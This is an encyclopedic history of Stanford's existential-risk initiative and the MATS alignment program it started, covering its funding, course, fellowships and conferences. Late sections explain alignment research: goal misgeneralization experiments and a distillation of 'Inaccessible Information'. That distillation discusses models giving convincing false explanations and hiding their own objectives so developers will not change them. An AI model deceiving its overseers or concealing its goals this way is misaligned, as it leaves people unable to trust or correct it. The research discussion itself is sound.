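# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the MATS alignment research program it started

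## The ideas, organisations and places involved

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a group of faculty and students at Stanford University in California that supports research on threats to human survival. It opened in May 2020 and belongs to the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. In autumn 2021 its organisers began a small training program for aspiring researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They named it ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. MATS soon based itself in Berkeley, took funding from charities outside the university and became an independent organisation. It has since changed its name twice, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

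### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. COVID-19 did not meet that definition even in the spring of 2020, because civilisation can recover from a pandemic that kills millions and then passes. Stephen Luby, the Stanford epidemiologist who led SERI with Paul Edwards, director of the university's program in science, technology and society, explained the distinction in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). He described the worst case short of extinction as a world that had lost its science and its art, with humanity "reduced to being largely illiterate" and no hope of recovery.

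Luby and Edwards taught a course on four threats they thought might reach that level: nuclear war, climate change, natural or engineered plague, and AI that people can no longer control. SERI's early announcements used the phrase "global catastrophic risks" to mean much the same thing. Other writers use it more loosely, for any worldwide disaster, including ones humanity would recover from.

### Alignment in theory and in experiment

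Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a score for it to achieve, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers until the score is high. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The outer alignment problem is that the score may not capture what the developers wanted. The inner alignment problem is that, even if the score is right, training may produce a system with a different objective that happened to score well on the training examples. According to the paper, the inner alignment problem arises when the trained system is itself an "optimizer", meaning that it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that rate highly by an objective of its own.

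In their example, a program in a maze earns 1 point if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and the doors in every training maze happen to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores throughout training, so the scores cannot favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program may head for a door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. The second outcome is worrying because the program is still skilled in the new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

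Hubinger and colleagues reasoned about this maze without building it, and SERI's organisers called this kind of work alignment theory. When a reader asked for a definition in December 2021, SERI replied that the term covered work to "reason about alignment from first principles" as opposed to running experiments, and gave *Risks from Learned Optimization* as the first example. The choice was natural because Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, was then the only mentor in the MATS trial.

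*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), is the experimental counterpart. It describes programs trained to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of the screen, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved it to random places. The trained program still dodged the obstacles competently, but it had learned to go right, so it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

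One of their other tests tried out an idea of Hubinger's. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, the program learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had mattered more than shape, although the training had not specified either.

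The experiments showed that the failure happens in real trained systems and gave an idea of how hard it is to prevent, neither of which reasoning alone could do. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Even the program trained only with the coin at the far right missed it less often than a player that could not see it, so the program had not learned to ignore the coin altogether.

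But the games did not settle the theorists' main question. Langosco and colleagues inferred goals from behaviour. They counted a case as goal misgeneralization when the program scored badly in the new setting but its movements still looked more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of arbitrary rules. Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimizer by what happens inside it, so watching the mouse cannot establish whether it is one. That requires looking inside the network or arguing about what training is likely to produce.

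SERI had to choose where new researchers should start, and it chose theory. One reader of the December 2021 announcement was more interested in a program for work on present-day systems.

### Effective altruism and its student groups

The students behind SERI came largely out of effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to decide where money or a career would do the most good. Many effective altruists give great weight to people not yet born, and extinction would prevent any of those people from living. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of the Stanford student group, told The Stanford Daily that preventing such catastrophes followed from wanting the future to go well.

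Universities mattered to the movement because most students have not yet settled on a career. Few have much money to donate, but they have about forty years of work ahead of them. The reasoning was that an organiser who persuaded one classmate to change career plans might add as much useful work as the organiser's own career would. This assumes that the new career does more good than the old one would have, which is hard to check when the work is meant to prevent disasters that have never happened.

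By 2019 the movement was also paying people to do this organising. Jeyapragasan got into it partly by luck. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, he said he used to skip the Stanford group's Sunday meetings because he had homework due on Mondays. In 2019 he went to a retreat for group organisers in place of another Stanford member who could not attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local groups, hosted the retreat, and he learned there that it offered grants to organisers. He took one, and spent about 40 hours a week on the Stanford group while finishing a master's degree. The group had previously had one active organiser. Within a year it was among the largest in the movement, and its members were helping to run SERI.

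Outsiders have described the same activity less kindly. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) described wealthy technology donors "recruiting an army of elite college students" to work on rogue AI ahead of other threats, and noted a fellowship that could pay student leaders as much as $80,000 a year. The money was real, but the charge of fixation on AI doesn't fit SERI's beginnings well. Applicants to its first summer program, in 2020, proposed work on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change. The concentration on AI came later, much of it through MATS.

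### Open Philanthropy and BERI

The largest of those donors was Open Philanthropy, the main funder of both SERI and MATS. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. Its staff look for causes and grantees and recommend grants. It has no traditional endowment, and Good Ventures has supplied most of the money. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, but the grants that built SERI and MATS carry the old name. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz up to then at over $4 billion.

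Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes by three tests: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little other philanthropists already spend on it, and how much more money could achieve. AI safety, which it has funded since 2015, did especially well on the second test because hardly anyone else was funding it. For a cause such as lead poisoning, staff can compare grants by a measured result like the amount of lead in people's blood. Coefficient Giving concedes that such calculations are less useful for catastrophic risks, where its staff rely more on judgement and on intermediate goals, such as increasing the number of trained researchers. A student program with no track record could therefore win a grant if a program officer thought well of the people and the plan.

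Much of this money reached SERI's projects through another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. By July 2022, BERI had received over $7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, about twice what Open Philanthropy had given.

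BERI mainly buys things, hires people and pays bills for researchers at universities, and does little research of its own. A professor with a grant inside a university has to follow the university's rules on hiring, purchasing and contracts, which suit laboratories and long appointments better than small, quick projects. If the donor instead gives the money to BERI for the professor's group, BERI can spend it directly. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), written by BERI's head, lists typical jobs: taking on a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a contractor abroad, keeping up a monthly software subscription, or buying from a supplier that the university does not use. BERI did a larger job for SERI, using a grant from Open Philanthropy to pay stipends to SERI's summer research fellows, who were Stanford students, although BERI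 is a charity outside Stanford.

In January 2022, BERI surveyed the people it had helped. Respondents estimated that 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI, and that another 54% would have taken more time or effort. These figures probably overstate BERI's effect. Only 28 of the 58 people it approached replied, all of them had received a free service, and the averages give someone with one small purchase the same weight as someone with a dozen projects. Researchers nevertheless continued to seek BERI's help, and by the start of 2024 it was working with 37 university groups. It has named Stanford, Oxford and MIT among the places it serves.

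BERI's help was for university groups, so one survey respondent who left such a group no longer qualified and had to move the work to another organisation. MATS also began with BERI handling its money, but by June 2024 it was receiving a grant in its own name, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research*.

### Berkeley, UC Berkeley and Stanford

Despite its name, BERI is not part of the University of California, Berkeley, a large public university usually called UC Berkeley or simply Berkeley. The university is in the city of Berkeley, where many alignment organisations that are not part of the university also have offices. These include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Constellation, an independent research centre that runs a shared workspace. In a job advertisement, *Site Operations Lead*, Constellation said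 that over 100 people from dozens of AI safety organisations come through the workspace each week.

MATS and UC Berkeley are separate institutions with separate funding, though they overlap in people and interests because the university has its own alignment researchers. In 2022, SERI invited applications for a summer program "fostering an academic community in Berkeley, California". The scholars were going to the city, though the phrase could suggest the university's campus.

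Stanford is a private university beside Palo Alto, across San Francisco Bay from Berkeley. The two are about 30 miles (50 kilometres) apart in a straight line and about 40 miles by road, an hour's drive when traffic is light. A student could make the trip for a talk or a weekend event, but few would make it every day.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Academic year 2018–19 | Luby and Edwards teach "Preventing Human Extinction" at Stanford for the first time, in the spring term. |
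| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to Stanford for education on global catastrophic risks, as the EA Forum notes. |
| 15 May 2020 | SERI opens, with Luby and Edwards as its leaders. |
| Autumn 2021 | SERI runs a six-week trial of MATS with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy recommends its first grants to BERI for MATS. |
| Summer 2022 | The second MATS cohort meets in Berkeley. |
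| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy recommends MATS grants that name AI Safety Support, another charity, as BERI's partner in place of SERI. |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant directly to MATS Research. |
| Summer 2025 | MATS runs its eighth cohort, MATS 8.0. |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. |
| 2026 | SERI holds a symposium at Stanford on emerging technologies, while MATS continues as an independent program. |

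## From a course on human extinction to student fellowships, 2018 to 2022

SERI began with a class for first-year students. In summer 2017, Stephen Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, and asked whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had just accepted a post at Stanford and was still living in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He said yes within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They worked on the course in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019.

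Both men had come to the subject through nuclear weapons. Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, beside an air command base that he thought was especially exposed to Soviet missiles. He became an epidemiologist and spent part of his career at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science, first studied the role of computers in nuclear war. He told The Stanford Daily that he then worked on climate change for 30 years. Between them they could teach three of the course's four threats from their own research. The fourth was AI, and neither man was an AI researcher, though Edwards had written his first book on the field's military origins.

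### The course

Stanford required every first-year student to take one course from a list called Thinking Matters, and "Preventing Human Extinction" was number 65 on it. The course covered climate change and other environmental damage, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and misaligned AI. Luby and Edwards also taught why societies are slow to recognise such threats and bad at judging their scale.

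Each student researched one threat. The first assignment was to describe how humanity might end, and the second was to find ways to make that less likely. One student wrote about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another about a misaligned AI system that causes human extinction. Vinjai Vale, who took the class, told The Stanford Daily that dwelling only on the problems could be depressing, but that looking for solutions gave some hope.

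The second run, in spring 2020, coincided with the first months of COVID-19. Edwards and Luby added more material on pandemics and drew lessons from the new virus. For Edwards, one lesson was that people had changed their daily behaviour more abruptly than any environmental campaigner could have hoped, yet global carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by only 5 to 8%. He concluded that voluntary changes in behaviour would not stop climate change and that the infrastructure had to change.

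About 100 students took the course that spring. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student organiser who became SERI's program director, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he believed it had been the most popular Thinking Matters course for two years. He admitted that the title was provocative. Some of the demand came from the requirement that every first-year student take a course from the list, though they could have chosen a different one.

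The two teachers disagreed about AI. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and weapons that select their own targets, but he found that some were more concerned that an AI as capable as a human might destroy mankind. In 2023 he told The Washington Post that he still considered climate change the bigger threat. He dismissed the idea that AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, because he thought people would remain "in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years. Luby found the students' concern more persuasive and had reordered his lessons on AI to emphasize the imminent risks. This disagreement between SERI's leaders may be part of the reason it never became purely an AI program.

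### How the course became an initiative

Luby was surprised by how much interest the first run attracted. He recalled that somebody from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", then contacted him and Edwards, and that Open Philanthropy contacted him directly. The Stanford Daily corrected its article two days after publication to state that Jeyapragasan had not linked Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy's funding, and that he had designed SERI with other people.

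The first funding came in December 2019, before SERI had a name, when Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $250,000 for student education about global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a plan for Luby and Edwards to expand their existing work, with student research and a speaker series. Both were fellows at CISAC, which Open Philanthropy had supported before.

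SERI opened five months later, on 15 May 2020. Four groups at Stanford created it together: CISAC, Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruists, and the program in science, technology and society that Edwards directed. Around 20 undergraduates took part at the start, some from the course and some from the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. Edwards's program also created a track for its majors, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions". The track was broader than the course and included disasters that threaten many people but not everyone, such as a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area or a campaign of genocide.

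The professors provided the course and a home within the university, and the students did most of the organising. Jeyapragasan led part of the work on the first summer program. He had spent earlier summers on research in health policy, statistics and machine learning, and had concluded that research did not suit him. When he asked experienced people in effective altruism what to do after graduating, nearly all of them told him to organise full time, and they were enthusiastic about SERI in particular. Stanford then hired him to run it. In spring 2022, two years after the launch, he was still its only full-time employee. Luby and Edwards set the general strategy and handled some of the administration, and students did much of the rest.

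Jeyapragasan started with a paid, supervised summer program so that students could find out whether they liked existential risk research, and whether they were good at it, before committing a career to it. He told 80,000 Hours that a student who wants to be a software engineer can find standard textbooks, interview guides and internships, some meant for first-year students, while one who wanted to work on existential risk had hardly any such steps to follow.

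### Who paid for it

The December 2019 grant was enough to start SERI but not to keep it going for long. Open Philanthropy followed it with a much larger grant of $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant gives no date, but Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* puts it in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy described a later grant as following its "January 2021 support for SERI".

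Open Philanthropy first made a small grant to Luby and Edwards, two professors with a popular course, and then increased its support sixfold. Most of the money came eight months after the launch, when SERI had already completed one summer program, although The Washington Post wrote that Open Philanthropy had awarded the two more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Paid to | Purpose |
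|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Stanford University | Student research and speakers |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years | SERI | Fellowships, research, careers, speakers, faculty support |
| March or May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | BERI | Stipends for summer fellows |
| May 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | SERI, through BERI | General support |
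| By June 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $125,000 | SERI | Not stated |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | BERI | Summer fellowship |

Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the grant for stipends to May 2021, while Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* refers to support in March 2021. One may be the date of the decision and the other the date of payment. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists the $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, as a donor.

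The six grants add up to about $2.5 million, and Open Philanthropy gave 93% of it. Although SERI was based at Stanford, one outside donor could have closed most of it down by not renewing its grants. Edwards, its co-director, had no tenured post at Stanford and lived on grants and gifts, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. In 2021 SERI was looking for $100,000 a year towards his salary and a similar amount for a postdoctoral researcher, who would also teach one or two undergraduate courses on existential risk.

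Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended SERI to its donors. It argued mainly that CISAC and Stanford gave a young project credibility, and that other leading universities might copy it. Its assessment of the quality of the work was not really independent, because it relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received Open Philanthropy grants, as it disclosed. It also conceded that SERI's effect would be slow and hard to measure. An undergraduate who becomes interested in existential risk may not be able to act on it for many years, and by then SERI will be one influence among several.

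### How the summer fellowship worked

The first fellowship ran entirely online for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020, and was open only to Stanford students. SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 projects and to pay each undergraduate $7,500, or about $19 an hour for a 40-hour week. The stipends would have cost $75,000 to $150,000 in total, less than the first grant.

Applicants needed a mentor and a research proposal. In May 2020 The Stanford Daily reported that students had to find the mentor themselves. Less than two weeks later, in its article on the course, the newspaper reported that SERI matched applicants with mentors who had experience with the risk the applicants wanted to study. Perhaps students were expected to find their own mentors, and SERI helped those who knew no suitable professor.

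More students applied than SERI could afford to fund. Jeyapragasan was impressed by how detailed the proposals were, and the newspaper reported that accepting everyone would have taken millions of dollars. That seems high, because $1 million would have paid for 133 students at $7,500 each, and the newspaper mentioned only "scores" of detailed applications. Students who were not accepted could do a part-time project or attend talks, some given by the summer mentors.

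After the first summer, SERI wrote *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*. It limited proposals to 500 words and asked applicants for a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that the answer would reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe, and their main doubts about the proposal.

The third of these was the hardest to satisfy. SERI told applicants that a project had to be helpful as well as relevant, and asked them to consider who might use the findings, what those people would decide differently, and how the research would reach them. It advised that studying the worst cases was usually best. The program's scope included questions about the worst outcomes that could follow from solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away), but not questions about the effects of climate change on health in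 California.

SERI also gave examples for its other tests. It judged that asking which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics was too much for ten weeks, but that building simple mathematical models of how two states bargain in a crisis, to look for ways of preventing rapid escalation, was feasible. It did not count "I will use my studies of economics" as a method, and preferred a proposal to take an existing database of the world's climate laws, record which laws between 1990 and 2020 referred to a target, and write a program to extract the useful information. Its example of a clear route to impact was a plan for specifying how to screen DNA orders so that nobody could use a commercial supplier to build a pandemic virus.

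These rules made it harder for climate projects to get in. Climate change had been the most common subject of proposals in the first year, but two of SERI's five examples of what not to submit were climate questions. One was the California question, and the other was how the "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the damage done by each extra tonne of emissions, might justify faster cuts. Both are respectable academic subjects, but SERI could not see how the answers would help prevent a collapse of civilisation. Students of nuclear war or engineered viruses had less to explain, because research on those subjects usually dealt with the worst case already.

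SERI also told applicants to read earlier research before writing, and offered office hours. Its reading list included academic publications and informal posts on the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Edwards told The Washington Post in 2023 that this kind of writing was readable and that comments from other users worked as a form of peer review. But he said it avoided proper vetting by experts, and spoke of an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

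Fellows worked on their projects full time and met regularly with a mentor. In *SERI Summer Fellowship*, its call for the 2025 fellowship, SERI promised weekly advising from a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert, along with talks, discussion groups and social events. The social side had been important from the beginning. Amy Dunphy, a student involved in 2020, told The Stanford Daily that SERI wanted to be a community of friends who enjoyed spending time together.

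In 2021 SERI opened the program to applicants from anywhere in the world. The organisers thought that going online had removed the main reason to limit it to Stanford. The program stayed online and again lasted ten weeks. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, was not running its own summer fellowship that year, so its staff helped with SERI's. The $210,000 for stipends would have paid for 28 fellows at the 2020 rate, well above the maximum number for the first summer.

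### What the fellows studied

At least one early fellow worked on AI. When Founders Pledge described SERI in 2021, it gave two examples of past projects, both probably from the first summer. One was a study of the "nuclear hotline", a direct line that lets rival leaders talk during a crisis. The other was an attempt to forecast AI "takeoff" speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to something far greater. A faster takeoff would leave people less time to notice a problem and correct it.

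For the following year there is a list of nine projects, in SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*. Going by their titles, they divide as follows:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI | 3 |
| Pandemics and biotechnology | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 |
| Climate and environment | 1 |
| More than one threat | 2 |

AI projects were a minority of the nine that SERI chose to feature, though these nine may not be typical of the whole group. Two of the three AI projects were technical, and the third was about how China makes AI policy. One of the two mixed projects proposed treaties that countries would have their own reasons to keep, to reduce the danger from technology races. Even if that project is counted as AI, more than half of the nine were on other subjects. Climate change, the most popular subject among the first year's applicants, had only one project, on managing ecosystems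 that have changed beyond their historical state.

The more technical of the AI projects was on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns a given score, while in inverse reinforcement learning it infers from behaviour what score the person or machine was trying to achieve. If this worked well, developers would not have to write down everything people care about, because an AI system could infer it. But people make mistakes, and a program that treats a bad chess player's every move as deliberate will infer that the player wanted to lose. The fellow's project dealt with such imperfect demonstrations where several agents act at once, so that the best move for each depends on what the others do. It also compared assumptions about how the agents choose.

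Another fellow planned diets for a world without enough sunlight. Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war, or ash and gases from a huge volcanic eruption, could darken the sky for years, and ordinary crops would fail. Most of the deaths might then come from hunger. The fellow studied whether "resilient foods", which people could still produce in such conditions, could make up a balanced diet. The project fits SERI's instructions well because it starts from the worst case and tries to make it survivable, though it does nothing to prevent a nuclear war.

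The nuclear project was closer to ordinary political science. It examined how nationalism, the media and public opinion in India affect the risk of nuclear war in South Asia. One of the two biology projects modelled an outbreak of a form of H5N1 bird flu that spreads between people, and the other looked at the safety of engineered communities of microbes.

### Conferences and imitators

SERI held its first conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. It was online and free, and the application took about five minutes. SERI advertised Toby Ord as a speaker and offered to post his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, to anyone it accepted. Other speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had negotiated the New START treaty on nuclear weapons. SERI was less than a year old,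 and Stanford's name must have helped it attract these speakers.

The organisers wanted the conference to connect funders with people who needed grants, and employers with people who needed jobs. SERI's *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* lists the guests who answered questions, including Jaan Tallinn, the investor who had given BERI most of its early money, and Ajeya Cotra, a senior analyst at Open Philanthropy. Luby joined a panel on teaching about the long-term future with professors from Oxford, Yale and MIT who taught their own courses.

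The second conference, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was also online and was meant for a more senior audience. According to SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, it was mainly for faculty, graduate students and professionals, and undergraduates had to show they already knew the subject well. SERI advertised the philosopher Will MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it described as an existential risk philanthropist and the richest person in the world under 30. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

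Students elsewhere soon set up similar groups. Jeyapragasan said the first conference was a large part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) at the University of Cambridge in England. CERI gives its founding date as April 2021, the month of the conference, so its founders either acted very quickly or already had plans that the conference encouraged. In the summer of 2022, CERI ran its own paid 10-week fellowship, described in *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship*. SERI's organisers also helped with the curriculum of a Cambridge course on AI safety. The Chicago School of Existential Risk offered a 12-week summer fellowship on AI and biosecurity.

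When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for outreach to young people, it named the SERI and Future of Humanity Institute summer programs among the examples it had supported, and said there was room for many more. A commenter on the EA Forum reported that CERI had received 650 applications for 24 places. She complained that some rejected applicants had spent five hours or more on the form and received no feedback. Another applicant replied that having to turn a vague idea into a proposal had been worth the time anyway.

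From 2023 a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), ran CERI's fellowship, and CERI went back to being a student society. ERA's *Announcing ERA* gave confusion over names as one reason for the change, because there were by then a CHERI, a CERI, a SERI, a BERI and a LERI. The organisers also wanted to be free to run the program in other places. One reader thought dropping "Cambridge" was a mistake, because the university's prestige was worth more than a clearer name.

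### The fellowship in Berkeley, 2022

SERI's third fellowship, in Berkeley, was the first to meet in person. On 1 April 2022 SERI announced a paid program that would run for ten weeks between June and August. Applications closed on 17 April. SERI was looking mainly for undergraduates and graduate students, though anyone could apply.

Fellows could still choose from a broad range of subjects: technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, nuclear risk or climate change. SERI also accepted projects in "field building", which means recruiting and training more people for this work. MATS, which SERI's organisers had started the previous autumn, covered only alignment research.

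The 2021 program was online, so it treated students alike wherever they lived. The 2022 program met in person, but SERI could not help anyone obtain a visa, so it restricted international applicants to a remote version. A student in Europe had to take part from home, several time zones away from the fellows who shared an office.

An assistant organiser described how this worked in Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*. The account is undated, but it describes a Berkeley fellowship with some remote members, which matches the 2022 program. By this account, the fellowship had 30 researchers and lasted 12 weeks, two weeks longer than SERI had announced, possibly because the figure includes preparation. The organisers rented an office from the shared-workspace company WeWork and furnished it with help from their neighbours at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion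 site LessWrong. They put on talks and workshops, ran online events for the remote fellows, who were spread across the United States and Europe, and flew them to Berkeley for a three-day retreat.

All this cost more than an online program. Open Philanthropy's grant for the 2022 fellowship was $400,000, almost twice what it had given for stipends the year before. If the grant covered everything and the figure of 30 is right, the program cost about $13,000 per researcher. Open Philanthropy paid the grant to BERI, as it had in 2021. The Stanford program now took place in another city and was open to people with no connection to Stanford.

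SERI most likely chose Berkeley so that the fellows would be near people who already did this work, though its announcement gave no reason. The assistant organiser had gone there to learn from existential risk researchers, and had found an office next door to Lightcone. A few weeks before the program began, Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to make it easier for newcomers to find mentors and friends in the field. He thought the shared offices then opening in cities where effective altruists gathered had already made this much easier. The second MATS cohort also met in Berkeley that summer.

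## The autumn 2021 trial and the first MATS cohort

SERI's summer fellowship accepted projects on any existential risk, but MATS began with only alignment theory and a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. SERI's organisers planned a two-month research program under him and first held a six-week trial, which ended in early December 2021. Open Philanthropy funded the first cohort with a $195,000 grant, which BERI handled.

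### How the trial worked

The organisers recruited from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run by effective altruists in Cambridge, England, instead of holding an open call for applications. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can.) They asked the course's mentors which participants were promising, then interviewed those people. This was quick and meant that everyone arrived knowing the basic arguments, but it left out anyone who had learned the subject another way.

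SERI paid the scholars for ten hours a week, or about 60 hours in all. They first worked through a reading list by Hubinger. Each scholar then signed up for one piece of existing research that Hubinger had selected, usually a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and wrote a distillation and expansion of it, explaining it more clearly and taking it a little further. The organisers invited readers to vote and comment on the results, but Hubinger decided who went on to the research program.

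Sixty hours is a lot for an admission test. Ryan Kidd, a scholar in the trial who now runs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that even one later mentor's ten-hour test was an extreme example. But SERI paid for the time, and the scholars got a published article whether or not Hubinger chose them. The test was probably better at finding people who could understand and explain difficult work than at finding people with good ideas of their own, because most of the task was understanding someone else's idea.

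The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum between 7 and 17 December, a couple each day. Each scholar wrote about one piece of research, so the trial probably had about 10 to 15 scholars.

### What came after a reading group

The organisers wanted to help people move from a reading group to a part-time or full-time job in alignment. Someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals knew the main arguments, but had no supervisor, research topic or work to show an employer. In an older science, a doctorate would supply all three, but doctorates in alignment were still new. Daniel Filan, who later chose mentors for MATS, likes to say that he was the first person to start a PhD in AI safety.

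Scholars who passed the trial would pick a problem from another of Hubinger's lists and work on it alone or in a team. If he thought the research was good, the organisers hoped to support it for longer than two months. In the long term, they aimed to create a self-sustaining community in which new theorists would find mentors, problems and eventually jobs at research organisations.

One mentor could not support a community like that, so in 2021 the organisers were already looking for more. They asked any researcher Hubinger knew who liked one of the posts to consider mentoring its author. Kidd still considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. The organisers also expected to hold another round in the spring or summer of 2022.

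They said less about why they had chosen theory, offering only to discuss their reasons if that would be useful. Hubinger's own interests probably explain most of the choice. Theory was also easy to start with, because scholars working ten hours a week from home could do it without expensive computers or much engineering help.

### A distillation, step by step

Kidd chose *Inaccessible Information* (2020), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It starts with an AI model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Its developers can check the predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. To predict her well, the model may have formed a detailed picture of what she is thinking, yet it may be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" Christiano called such information inaccessible, and he thought AI systems would very plausibly come to hold important knowledge that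 people could not get at.

Kidd's version, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, began by broadening the definition of inaccessible information to roughly anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. Kidd then explained why the obvious remedy, training the model to explain its answers and having a person reward the good explanations, might fail. The person can reward only what seems good, so the training cannot favour a true explanation over an equally convincing false one. This is a danger when nobody can check an explanation directly and there is no trusted model to check it with. In weather forecasting, such a model might exist, because people could extend a short-range forecaster they already trust and use it to test a long-range hurricane forecaster.

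The false explanation may even have an advantage. In one of Kidd's examples, a model predicts that a man called Bob will refuse ice cream. The true reason is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days. The explanation "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" is false but sounds more sensible, so a person would probably reward it.

Kidd's other reason was that convincing explanations are simpler for a model to produce than true ones. A model that is good at predicting people can already work out which explanation they would find convincing. To give the true explanation, it would also have to translate its internal workings into terms people understand. If training favors simple solutions, it will favor a model that gives the convincing explanation.

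Information could also become inaccessible in two other ways. The first, drawn from Hubinger's work, was that a model that had acquired an objective of its own might hide it so that its developers would not change it. The second was that the model might use concepts people do not have. Suppose Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots that no human has thought of. If asked why she is coughing, the model might say what a person who saw the same symptoms would say, that Alice is sick. Christiano had argued that this kind of gap might be tolerable, because if people can recognise the harm that nanobots do to them, a capable AI system could protect them without their understanding the details.

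Most of this was explanation. The expansion came in the second half, where Kidd argued that powerful AI systems will probably be inaccessible by default. In difficult areas such as long-range forecasting, systems with more information will outperform systems with less, and making that information readable takes additional training. Developers in a hurry will therefore tend to release the less readable systems. Kidd also argued that several proposals for building advanced AI safely depended on extracting this hidden information, including inspecting a network with transparency tools and using AI only as an instrument for learning about the world.

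He then applied the idea to a new project from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had recently announced that it would collect people's explanations of the decisions made by a dungeon master, the narrator of a fantasy adventure game, and train an AI dungeon master to give such explanations itself. Kidd warned that the AI might instead learn to give its inspectors convincing but made-up explanations.

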